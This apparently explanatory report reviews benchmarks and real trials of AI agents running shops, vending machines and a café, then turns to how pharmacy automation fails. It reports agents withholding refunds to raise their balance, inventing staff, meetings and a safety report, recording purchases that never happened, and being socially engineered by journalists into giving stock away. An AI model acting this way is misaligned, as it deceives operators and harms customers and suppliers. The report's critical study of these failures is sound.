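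The agents may behave differently with real customers. They were told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, and a model that detects it is in a simulation may not pay refunds because the customers don't exist. Live trials are better evidence of how agents treat customers. But many shop owners would also tell an agent to maximise profit. Withholding refunds raises the final balance, so anyone who judges an agent only by the money it makes will reward it for doing so.

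### A supermarket for 180 days

A supermarket is a harder test because the agent has to manage many products at once, and some of them expire. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated store built from the sales records of Dominick's, an American grocery chain. The original version, from March 2026, tested eight models in stores of three difficulty levels. In June, Zhang and colleagues posted a rewritten version with a new title, newer models and a single store, so the results of the two versions aren't directly comparable.

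In the March version, the researchers compared three models in detail in the easiest store, which had five product categories. A hand-written policy lasted the full 180 days. The longest run by a model lasted 81 days before the store could no longer pay its rent. It used GPT-5.2 and a method that lets the agent revise its strategy only once a day. Zhang and colleagues say that this method makes agents more stable, but the other two models' average runs were slightly shorter with it than with a simpler daily review. Under each method, GPT-5.2's average run is as long as its longest, which suggests that it was run only once per method.

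The agents didn't cope well with a larger store. The hand-written policy sold about 9 different products a day in a store with five categories and about 35 in one with twenty. Six of the seven models listed sold between 3 and 7 in both. Some agents also planned around products that didn't exist or tried to order negative quantities. A hard check can reject an order for a product that isn't in the catalogue, but it won't detect that the agent has forgotten a real one.

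The June version has 96 products, each with five possible suppliers, and shelf space for 40 of them. The agent starts with 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent. Of seven models, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted all 180 days. Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four lasted 58 to 73. Zhang and colleagues report only the best run of each model, so a typical run was probably worse.

Even the agents that survived lost money. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 10,121, while the researchers' reference policy, a program with no language model, finished with 131,510. That program could read each supplier's true quality and the exact effect of each news event, which the agents had to infer from returns, reviews and news articles. The gap therefore reflects both the agents' lack of this information and their poor decisions.

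Zhang and colleagues identify three patterns behind the failures:

- **Acting without checking.** Before placing an order, an agent should look at its stock, recent sales, supplier prices and signs of quality such as return rates. GPT-5.5 checked everything relevant before 97% of its orders and price changes. Grok-4.3 never did.
- **Relying on the most visible number.** Across all runs, the agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best-quality one 22% of the time. With five suppliers, picking at random would find the best one 20% of the time. Customers returned 6.5% of what GPT-5.5 sold, compared with 2.0% for the reference policy.
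- **Losing track of products.** The agents ordered or repriced between one and eight products a day, while the reference policy handled 38. They also missed between 33% and 88% of the products that were selling best or had run out.

The last of these figures probably overstates the problem. It counts a popular product as missed if the agent hasn't reordered or repriced it in the past few days, even if it is well stocked and sensibly priced. The result on suppliers is stronger, because GPT-5.5 looked at nearly all the relevant information and still often chose badly. On average, its prices were also 18% away from the most profitable price in past sales, compared with 2% for the reference policy.

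An agent could fail even when little of its stock expired. MiniMax-M2.5 had the smallest share of expired goods, at 0.5% of all units sold or expired, slightly better than the reference policy, but it failed after 73 days.

### Twenty vending machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a simple rule that uses only information the agents can also see. A comparison with a program that has inside information can't show whether a shop would be better off with ordinary software.

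Each agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, in places such as factories, hotels, offices and blocks of flats. It starts with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Deliveries take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, no matter how much stock the staff load. Goods expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse. Expired units in a machine can still sell, and each sale of one brings a 1,000-yuan fine. The researchers based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines.

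The rule is a version of the order-up-to policy. It sets each product's target stock level from the critical ratio and the last 30 days of sales, and restocks the machines weekly. It also makes small price changes and keeps those that raise profit.

| | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Waste rate | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Simple rule | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
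| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

Every agent made money, but four of the five models did worse than the rule, and none of their 12 runs beat it. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs, which makes it an exception to the idea that language models can't manage stock over months. The researchers' figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol cost roughly $240 a run, compared with about $3 for DeepSeek, while the rule has no model cost.

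The waste rate here is the cost of stock that expired or that the agent threw away early, divided by that cost plus the cost of the goods properly sold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.16%, but it also kept very little stock in its machines. They were empty on 25% of *site-days* (one machine for one day), even though the warehouse held products that could have gone into them. The rule had almost the same waste rate, but its shelves were twice as full and it finished with twice the assets, so a manager who looked only at waste would miss the difference.

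The waste rate also misses stock that will never sell but hasn't expired yet. In one Kimi K3 run, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. One of those products had no recorded sales in that period and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it, but the agent ordered 80 more. At 0.03 yuan a unit, storing the 2,158 units cost about 65 yuan a day.

The final score also hides this kind of mistake, because unexpired stock counts at full cost on the last day and nothing that arrives in the last 30 days can expire before the run ends. RetailBench handles this better because its stock loses value steadily as it ages.

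Shi and colleagues describe three other failures:

- On day 170, another Kimi K3 run tried to restock seven sites with 49 separate allocations. The warehouse rejected all of them, because the agent had looked at the total of 4,701 units without checking which products they were.
- A DeepSeek agent visited a campus machine on two consecutive days. The machine had earned about 5 yuan in between, and the agent paid 35 to add four units.
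- On day 163, a GLM agent asked for four units of a product at each of four sites when only three units were left. It got an error and sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way.

The GLM agent understood its mistake each time but didn't change whatever had led to it. The wider results also give little sign that the agents learned to run the business better. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. DeepSeek's gross profit rose over time, but extra storage and visits used up most of the gain. The weather and holidays also changed between the two periods, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents got worse.

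These results come from three runs per model in one simulated world, with the same random seed. Three runs are enough to separate GPT-6.1 Sol from the others, but the order of the weaker models could easily change. Kimi K3 averaged 92,000 yuan, with a standard deviation of 42,000. The rule's result hardly changed when the researchers tried two other seeds, so lucky demand probably doesn't explain its lead. However, the researchers chose the profit margins, shelf lives and customers' sensitivity to price, and different choices might favour different methods.

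Shi and colleagues don't report how many expired units each agent sold. For a pharmacy, that would be the most important result, because the fine doesn't rule out such sales, even though it equals the cost of 28 visits.

### Correct diagnosis, bad order

An agent that runs out of stock may have missed a problem, or seen it and responded badly. Better data or forecasts would help with the first failure but not the second. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish the two.

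Over 26 weeks, the agent orders one product for an electronics importer. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week. Each missed sale costs $20. Six things can go wrong, involving demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal, but the agent sees only symptoms, such as longer waits at the port. Each week it must write down its reasons before ordering, which gives the researchers a record of what it believed.

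They compare each agent with two programs. One is a plain order-up-to rule that ignores all the symptoms. The other, the *fair reference policy*, sees exactly what the agent sees and works in three steps:

1. It keeps a probability for each possible state of each of the six problems and updates them every week from the new symptoms.
2. It uses those probabilities to simulate about 200 possible futures.
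3. It tries a short list of actions in each future, such as ordering more or paying for air freight, and takes the one with the lowest cost overall.

For example, suppose the program has information that trouble is developing at the canal. Each week, the simulation has a 50% chance of turning this into a real closure and a 20% chance of turning it into a false alarm. Both sharply reduce the number of ships passing through, and they look identical in the first week. When the program detects the drop, it calculates the chance of a real closure as 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.20), or about 71%. A week later, the two can be told apart from the traffic.

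The agent's *skill score* shows where its costs fall between those of the two programs:

skill = (cost of plain rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of plain rule − cost of reference policy)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the plain rule, and a score of 1 means it matched the reference policy. In one case, costs were $9,101 under the plain rule, $6,932 under the reference policy and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26.

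Deb and Krishnan ran four models through the same 50 cases:

| | Hidden problems detected | Average skill | Cases in which it beat the plain rule | Diagnosed problem weeks that ended in a stockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

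All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs were very different. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a rule that ignored the symptoms, even though they named problems slightly faster than the other two models. Deb and Krishnan call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 ordered too little. It identified congestion at the port in week 16 and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to improve. By week 22 the importer had been out of stock for two weeks. The model wrote that 104 units were on the way, enough for four to five weeks, and ordered nothing. But those units were held up by the congestion it had already identified. The importer ended four consecutive weeks with no stock, which cost it $660 to $823 a week. A new sea order in week 22 would have arrived too late to prevent this, so the damage came from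 earlier decisions. The reference policy placed modest orders throughout, and they arrived as the port cleared.

In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. The agent noticed the closure straight away, fixed its freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and demand was only about 20 a week. The importer still had to pay for all that stock after the canal reopened. The skill score for this case was −1.45.

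Overreaction also explains Claude's worst results. In all nine cases where it scored below zero, it spent more on air freight than the entire difference between its total cost and the plain rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so Claude was usually right about the problem but spent too much responding to it. GPT-5.4 tended not to use helpful tools. In 87% of the cases with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in a freight price in advance.

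The share of diagnosed weeks that ended in a stockout can be misleading. Grok has the lowest share but one of the worst skill scores, perhaps because it paid heavily to avoid running out. All four models ran out of stock more often in problem weeks they had diagnosed than in those they had missed, presumably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelf.

The detection rates are also generous. A small language model read the agents' reasons and marked which problems they named, with no penalty for naming a problem that didn't exist. An agent that complained about the port every week would have been credited with detecting every port problem. Grok and DeepSeek may therefore have detected problems slightly faster partly because they raised more false alarms, which the published figures don't count.

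The reference policy also has the advantage of using the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents got only a description in words. For instance, congestion at the port usually has an 85% chance of lasting another week. Claude identified the congestion correctly but didn't have this number, and relying on the port to clear was as much a bad forecast as a bad action. Some of what Deb and Krishnan count as a failure to act may therefore be a failure to predict how long a problem will last.

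This can't explain why two models did worse than the plain rule, which doesn't account for how long any problem lasts. The models had more information than the rule uses, and they used it to make more expensive decisions. Each model ran only once per case, but the 0.85 difference between the best and worst average scores is probably too large to be chance.

The same mistake could easily happen in a pharmacy during a shortage. An agent might correctly state in its written explanation that a wholesaler can't deliver a drug, but still subtract the 200 packs on back-order from its next order. A pharmacist who read the explanation might reasonably assume that the agent had dealt with the shortage. As with orders that never arrive, ordinary code can fix this, by subtracting only the packs due before the current stock runs out.

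## How agents have performed in real shops and a café

Real shoppers haggle, complain and make jokes, which simulated shoppers mostly don't do. Since early 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has put language-model agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, though none of these agents has handled medicine.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

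The best-known trial is Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In early 2025 they set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web and keep notes. It emailed Andon Labs to order goods or to ask for someone to fill the fridge, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

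Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and reordered products when they ran low. It also refused to sell harmful goods, but it lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became a craze, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking costs. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

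Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, a shop has to price a product a third above cost to break even. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

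It also made things up. For a time, it told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal only after recording an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that everything had been an April Fool's joke.

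Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode. The blazer got the attention, but the imaginary Sarah is a bigger problem for an agent that manages stock, because a delivery promised by someone who doesn't exist looks just like a real one in the agent's notes.

### What the second phase fixed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5) and several other changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

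| Change | What improved | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Finding goods, setting prices and completing ordinary sales | Customers could still talk the agent into bad deals |
| Purchase cost always visible in the stock system | The agent could see when a price was below cost | It could still give refunds and credit |
| Required research before each quote | Prices and delivery times became more realistic | Prices rose and customers waited longer |
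| A supervising agent | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half | Refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A separate agent for branded merchandise | Many of its products made a profit | It sold some hats very cheaply, for reasons nobody understood |

Anthropic made these changes gradually and sometimes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective was requiring Claudius to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price, rather than guess as it had before.

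The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets and decided whether Claudius could be lenient with customers. It refused more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or nearly 90% of the total. Refunds and credits also cost the shop more than the discounts they replaced, because the shop gave up the whole price. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash's supervision.

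Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25. A spreadsheet would have calculated the correct figure, $12,350.80. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

The agents also missed legal problems. They were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until a colleague told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The agents' required research covered prices and delivery times but not the law, so it couldn't reveal either mistake.

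Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from partway through this work, is harsher. By then the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a $1 promotion and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. The agent estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. It cancelled orders after someone asked whether the promotion made financial sense.

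In another case, an impostor persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. None were sold, because a person still had to complete every purchase. A person also had to complete Claudius's purchases in the second phase, when it had no access to a payment system. Claudius therefore achieved its better results while working with a human buyer, who could stop the worst orders.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

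In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try the agent. Their machine was a cabinet attached to a fridge. It had no sensors, so a reporter had to load the goods and record what was inside. She gives her account in *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025).

The agent started with $1,000 and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. While only a few colleagues could message it, it followed its rules and refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel, set out to change its mind, and persuaded it to cut every price to zero. It also ordered a PlayStation, some wine and a live fish and gave them all away, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation. The agent ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

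At this stage, a person had to approve every purchase, but the PlayStation still arrived. The approver was the reporter writing about the experiment, who had little reason to spoil it. Approving purchases also didn't protect stock already in the machine, because the agent could change prices by itself.

After a week, Anthropic switched the machine to Claude Sonnet 4.5, added another agent, Seymour Cash, as supervisor and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while, Claudius turned down requests for special treatment. Then a journalist made false claims about who controlled the business. Claudius told Seymour Cash that this looked like fraud, and Seymour Cash demanded proof. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the claims, and everything was free again.

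The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* suggests that very long chat histories may have overloaded the agent's context window. This may explain some of its lapses, but the agents had identified the fraud before they gave in to it. Models in the importer simulation failed in a similar way when they diagnosed a problem at the port and still placed the wrong order.

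Few customers would spend hours trying to fool a vending machine, but suppliers deal with an agent every week and could gain a lot from fooling it once.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs moved on to a full shop in April 2026. According to Observer, the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the Sonnet 5.5 in the simulation with 20 vending machines. Luna hired two people to work in the shop, with Andon Labs as their formal employer.

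Luna stocked the shop with candles, prints, games, snacks and books, including *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate, who visited in September and compared the stock to joke Christmas presents. Nobody else was there when he arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon. Most of this stock lasts for years, so the shop provides little evidence of how an agent handles expiry dates.

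Luna estimated the shop's monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. The true loss may be larger, because the estimate leaves $6,800 after rent for two full-time workers, new stock, electricity and the use of the model, which is very little in San Francisco. By September, the original $100,000 was down to $60,000. At the estimated rate of loss, the remaining money would last another seven to ten months, but the lease has more than two years to run.

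Accounts of Luna's independence differ. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from 13 days after the opening, Luna claimed to have approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards with no human involved. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. One of the shop's workers told *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, especially since similar agents have invented colleagues and meetings.

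Luna also repeatedly asked staff to pick up a built-in electrical cover, which it mistook for a loose coaster in photos of the shop floor. A person would have needed to be told only once that the cover was part of the floor.

In a more serious lapse, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human*. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. It then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

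The policy was still in Luna's stored notes, but the agent didn't look there. A stock agent could fail in the same way with a rule such as "never order this cheese in August", and each order would look normal to anyone who didn't know the rule.

### The Stockholm café

The clearest examples of bad stock orders come from the café, which opened on 18 April 2026 with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) says that Mona checks messages and tasks roughly every 30 minutes and is dormant in between. Human baristas make the coffee.

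*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the café's first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff told it they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista said he couldn't use the canned tomatoes or ten litres of cooking oil for anything on Mona's menu.

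Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the café's fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes last for years, so this purchase could lower the café's waste rate even while the cans sat unused.

Mona also had trouble ordering bread, which had to arrive fresh. Some days it ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' daily deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window. She said in an interview carried by Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* that once old orders drop out of that window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

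Lost memory could explain duplicate orders, but not the eggs. Mona bought them in the first week of stocking the café, and the problem was that the café had no stove. Lost memory doesn't fully explain the bread either, because ordinary software could remind the agent an hour before a bakery's fixed daily deadline. The software could also show the agent all recent and open orders before each purchase.

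Mona chose some suppliers just as carelessly. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, because that company didn't ask for the Swedish digital ID that Mona lacked. After making a mistake with an order, Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Willison, a software developer, objects that the people who received these emails never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should check messages before they go out. Checking is also in a shop's own interest, since suppliers may otherwise stop taking an agent's orders seriously.

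The café made about $1,068 in its first week. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reported in May that sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 was left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the low balance was weak evidence of how the café would do later.

Business looked worse by November, when the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Ten sales would have to average about $15 each to match the first week's takings. On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's takings, before it paid for coffee, wages or rent. Even perfect ordering wouldn't have made those days profitable, though a bigger café might spread the fees over more customers.

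### Four causes of failure

Most of these failures have one of four causes:

| Cause | Clearest examples | What the agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing physical knowledge | Eggs without a stove; the electrical cover | A list of equipment, and a lasting record of what staff tell it |
| Lost memory | The attendance policy; probably some of the bread orders | Software that shows it the relevant rule or past order at the right moment |
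| Pressure from people | Discounts at Anthropic; free stock at the newsroom | Price limits that it can't change, whoever asks |
| Poor cost sense | Metal cubes sold at a loss; the electricity contract | Purchase costs and competing prices before each decision |

The agents' judgment about costs seems to have improved most. In Project Vend, newer models with better information set sensible prices, at least when customers weren't trying to trick them. The agents found pressure from people harder to handle, and instructions alone didn't solve the problem. Anthropic suspects that its models are too accommodating because it trains them to be helpful assistants.

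The same eagerness to please may explain some of the invented details. Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found involved making something up to satisfy a customer. An Andon Labs employee asked one agent for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent supplied a date, a list of findings and a false link, and claimed to have emailed the full document. It ran on a small model from the GPT-OSS family, which the Flowr supermarket design also uses to write its final answers. In a pharmacy, an invented temperature log for a vaccine fridge could lead staff to give patients spoiled vaccines.

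Giving an agent too many tasks at once can make its memory problems worse. In 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

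False notes like these would make later orders too small under an order-up-to policy. A hard check can prevent this by counting goods as on order only when the supplier's system has confirmed them.

### One company and no comparison

Andon Labs was involved in all of these trials and wants people to hear about them. Its two founders told Observer they hope to start a wider discussion of what AI can do. One of them, Axel Backlund, said that if people focus only on the failures, "the message that these are actually quite capable doesn't come across". The company has also had a commercial interest since September 2026, because it is opening its platform for AI-run businesses to others. Still, it has published many embarrassing mistakes, including some that nobody outside the company would have discovered.

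Funny mistakes, such as an order for six thousand napkins, also spread further than routine successes. The published accounts don't say how many orders Luna or Mona placed in total, so readers can't calculate how often either agent gets one wrong. Favourable claims need just as much care. Business Today described Luna's shop as "reportedly profitable" in April, but the later figures contradict this.

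Andon Labs says that customers at its host companies typically tried to trick the agents several times a day, and it accepts that this made the trials less realistic. An ordinary shop would face fewer of these attempts, but it also wouldn't have AI researchers watching the agent and correcting its mistakes.

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, the other founder, said of the vending machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He may be right, but none of the trials had a person run a matching machine or shop with the same budget. Without that comparison, the losses are hard to judge. Many new shops lose money in their first year, and a human manager might also have struggled with a rent of $7,500 a month. Andon Labs already has several vending machines, so it could assign some to agents, some to people and some to a simple reorder rule, then compare profit, waste and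 empty shelves over the same months.

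## What pharmacy automation shows about risk to patients

Hospitals have used machines to count drugs and request refills since the 1990s. These machines follow fixed rules and are simpler than the agents in those trials, none of which handled medicine, but their failures show how a stock error can reach a patient.

### How cabinets and robots handle stock

An *automated dispensing cabinet* is a computer-controlled medicine cabinet on a hospital ward. A nurse logs in, chooses a patient and a drug, and takes the dose from a drawer. The cabinet then subtracts it from the stock record.

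Each drug has a maximum level, say 20 vials, and a lower reorder level, say 8. When the count falls to 8, the cabinet sends the pharmacy a request for 12 more. A technician loads them into the right pocket and enters an expiry date, which should be the earliest of any vial in the pocket. The software uses these dates to list drugs that are due to expire so that pharmacy staff can remove them. Most cabinets don't read the labels of the vials inside, so both the count and the list depend on what people enter.

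The ordering formulas left out a risk of setting a high maximum. According to *Automated Dispensing Cabinets and Devices*, from Canadian Prescriber's Letter, too much of a drug in a cabinet makes it easier for a nurse to give an overdose by accident, while too little can delay treatment.

A pharmacy robot usually works in the pharmacy itself. One common type stores whole packs on shelves inside a closed machine and fetches them with a mechanical arm. It scans each pack as it arrives and records its position, so it can hold two lots of a drug and pick the one that expires first. If the barcode has no expiry date, staff have to enter the date. Another type seals single doses into labelled packets. Orders to the wholesaler normally come from the pharmacy's separate stock software, which has its own minimum and maximum levels.

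### When a needed drug is missing

A cabinet sends a refill request only when its recorded count is low. If a nurse takes three vials but records two, the count still includes a vial that is gone, known as phantom stock, and the request goes out late or not at all.

Lichtner, Prgomet and Gates (2021), in *Challenges of digital commons*, describe this problem in a children's intensive care unit. They watched nurses use a cabinet for 54 hours and interviewed 19 nurses and four pharmacy and management staff. The unit kept running out of medicines, partly because the way nurses entered data disrupted the refill alerts. The researchers call this a "tragedy of the commons". A nurse caring for a very sick child gains little from entering data carefully, and a colleague later finds the pocket empty.

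*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that pharmacy staff blamed the nurses for not following the data-entry rules. Lichtner's team thinks more training may not be enough, and that hospitals may have to redesign the work to make accurate entries easier.

A missed dose can be fatal. *Bedside Medication Management* cites a British study in which omitted doses caused 18% of the medication incidents that led to death or serious harm. Doses are missed for many reasons, and the share due to empty dispensing cabinets is unknown, but hospitals can make empty cabinets less common. *Implementation and optimization of automated dispensing cabinet technology* reports that an American hospital's weekly stockout rate fell from 3.2% to 0.5% within eight months after staff reset the stock levels and changed which drugs the cabinets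 held.

### Six months of expired insulin

In August 2024, pharmacy staff at a hospital in North Carolina put a vial of Lantus, a long-acting insulin, into a ward cabinet. Lantus lasts 28 days outside the fridge, even unopened, so the vial's beyond-use date was 1 September. The vial had a label with that date, but whoever loaded it entered the manufacturer's later date into the cabinet. The vial stayed there until 14 March 2025. Inspectors found that nine patients had received insulin from it after its beyond-use date.

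Several safeguards failed. The pharmacy's daily list of expiring drugs used the date in the cabinet, so the vial never appeared on it. Monthly checks for expired stock also missed the vial. Two nurses who checked a dose together looked at the manufacturer's date. In all, six nurses were involved in giving the expired insulin, and none acted on the orange label.

After another nurse finally noticed the problem, a pharmacist looked at the vial, saw no contamination and didn't check who had received the insulin. Nobody filed an incident report, and the hospital's leaders learned about the nine patients only when inspectors visited in May.

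A stock agent reading the cabinet's record would have made the same mistake, because the record showed one vial in date. Ordinary software could have prevented the error by rejecting anything later than 28 days after the loading date. On a ward, this check matters more than the last-dose test, because nurses usually give each dose soon after taking it out.

Expired stock in automated dispensing cabinets may not be rare. *Use Strategies to Ensure Meds in ADCs Are In-Date*, from the trade newsletter Hospital Pharmacy Technician's Letter, mentions a hospital that found about one in 100 doses in its cabinets out of date. This figure comes from one unnamed hospital and covers doses in stock, not doses that patients received.

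### The wrong strength in the right drawer

The worst documented case involved heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Nurses used a very weak solution of it to keep newborn babies' intravenous lines clear. On 16 September 2006, a technician at Methodist Hospital in Indianapolis put vials of 10,000 units per millilitre in a cabinet drawer meant for vials of 10 units per millilitre. Several nurses took vials from the usual drawer and gave babies heparin at 1,000 times the intended strength. *Vial Mistakes Involving Heparin* (Vanderveen, 2009) reports that three babies died and three were injured.

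The technician had 25 years of experience, and the hospital had already tried to prevent this kind of error. *Preemie deaths prompt special heparin caution* reports that two children had received heparin overdoses there in 2001, after which the hospital allowed only one strength in children's areas. This sensible rule may have given nurses less reason to suspect that the drawer held another strength. The vials were the same size, with dark blue labels on one strength and light blue on the other.

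The cabinet's count would not have revealed the mistake, because the number of vials could have been correct. A barcode scan could have revealed it. Vanderveen lists a missed scan or missed second manual check before dispensing among the failures in this case and in a similar one a year later at Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that studies medication errors, reported the Indianapolis case, according to Drug Topics' *Caution heparin errors can have fatal results*. ISMP's *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* now include safe stocking and returns as a core element.

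Loading errors continued after the heparin deaths. A safety organisation run by ECRI received 227 reports of events involving cabinets from January to September 2016, according to ECRI's *PSO Compass Points*. Some pockets held the wrong drug or the wrong strength, and in one case heparin shared a bin with glucagon, which raises blood sugar. Voluntary reports like these show what can go wrong but not how often. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found that nearly 15% of medication error reports named a cabinet as the source of the drug, but many of those errors would have happened with an ordinary cupboard.

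An agent could also cause a mix-up by choosing a substitute. Vanderveen warns that shortages may force hospitals to accept heparin in unfamiliar strengths, which can lead to serious errors. An agent that orders a different strength from another wholesaler solves the supply problem, but nurses who expect the old vial will receive a new one. A pharmacist should approve any change of strength and tell the ward before the delivery arrives.

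### Controlled drugs that disappear

In 2015, Massachusetts General Hospital agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle federal claims about its handling of controlled drugs. Two of its nurses had stolen nearly 16,000 pills, mostly the opioid oxycodone, from its dispensing machines.

A nurse can steal drugs without making the stock count wrong, by signing out two tablets for a patient and keeping one, or by signing out a dose for someone who doesn't need it. The cabinet subtracts the tablets that were taken, so the daily count shows no shortage. But a patient may be left in pain, and the nurse may be treating patients while under the influence of opioids.

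A stock agent could make drug theft by staff worse, because theft looks like demand in the stock record. If theft doubles a ward's oxycodone withdrawals, an agent that forecasts from past withdrawals will raise the stock target and send more. To detect the theft, the hospital has to compare what staff took out with what patients received. Jung and colleagues describe an American project that compared cabinet withdrawals with anaesthesia records in near real time and reduced the number of mismatches.

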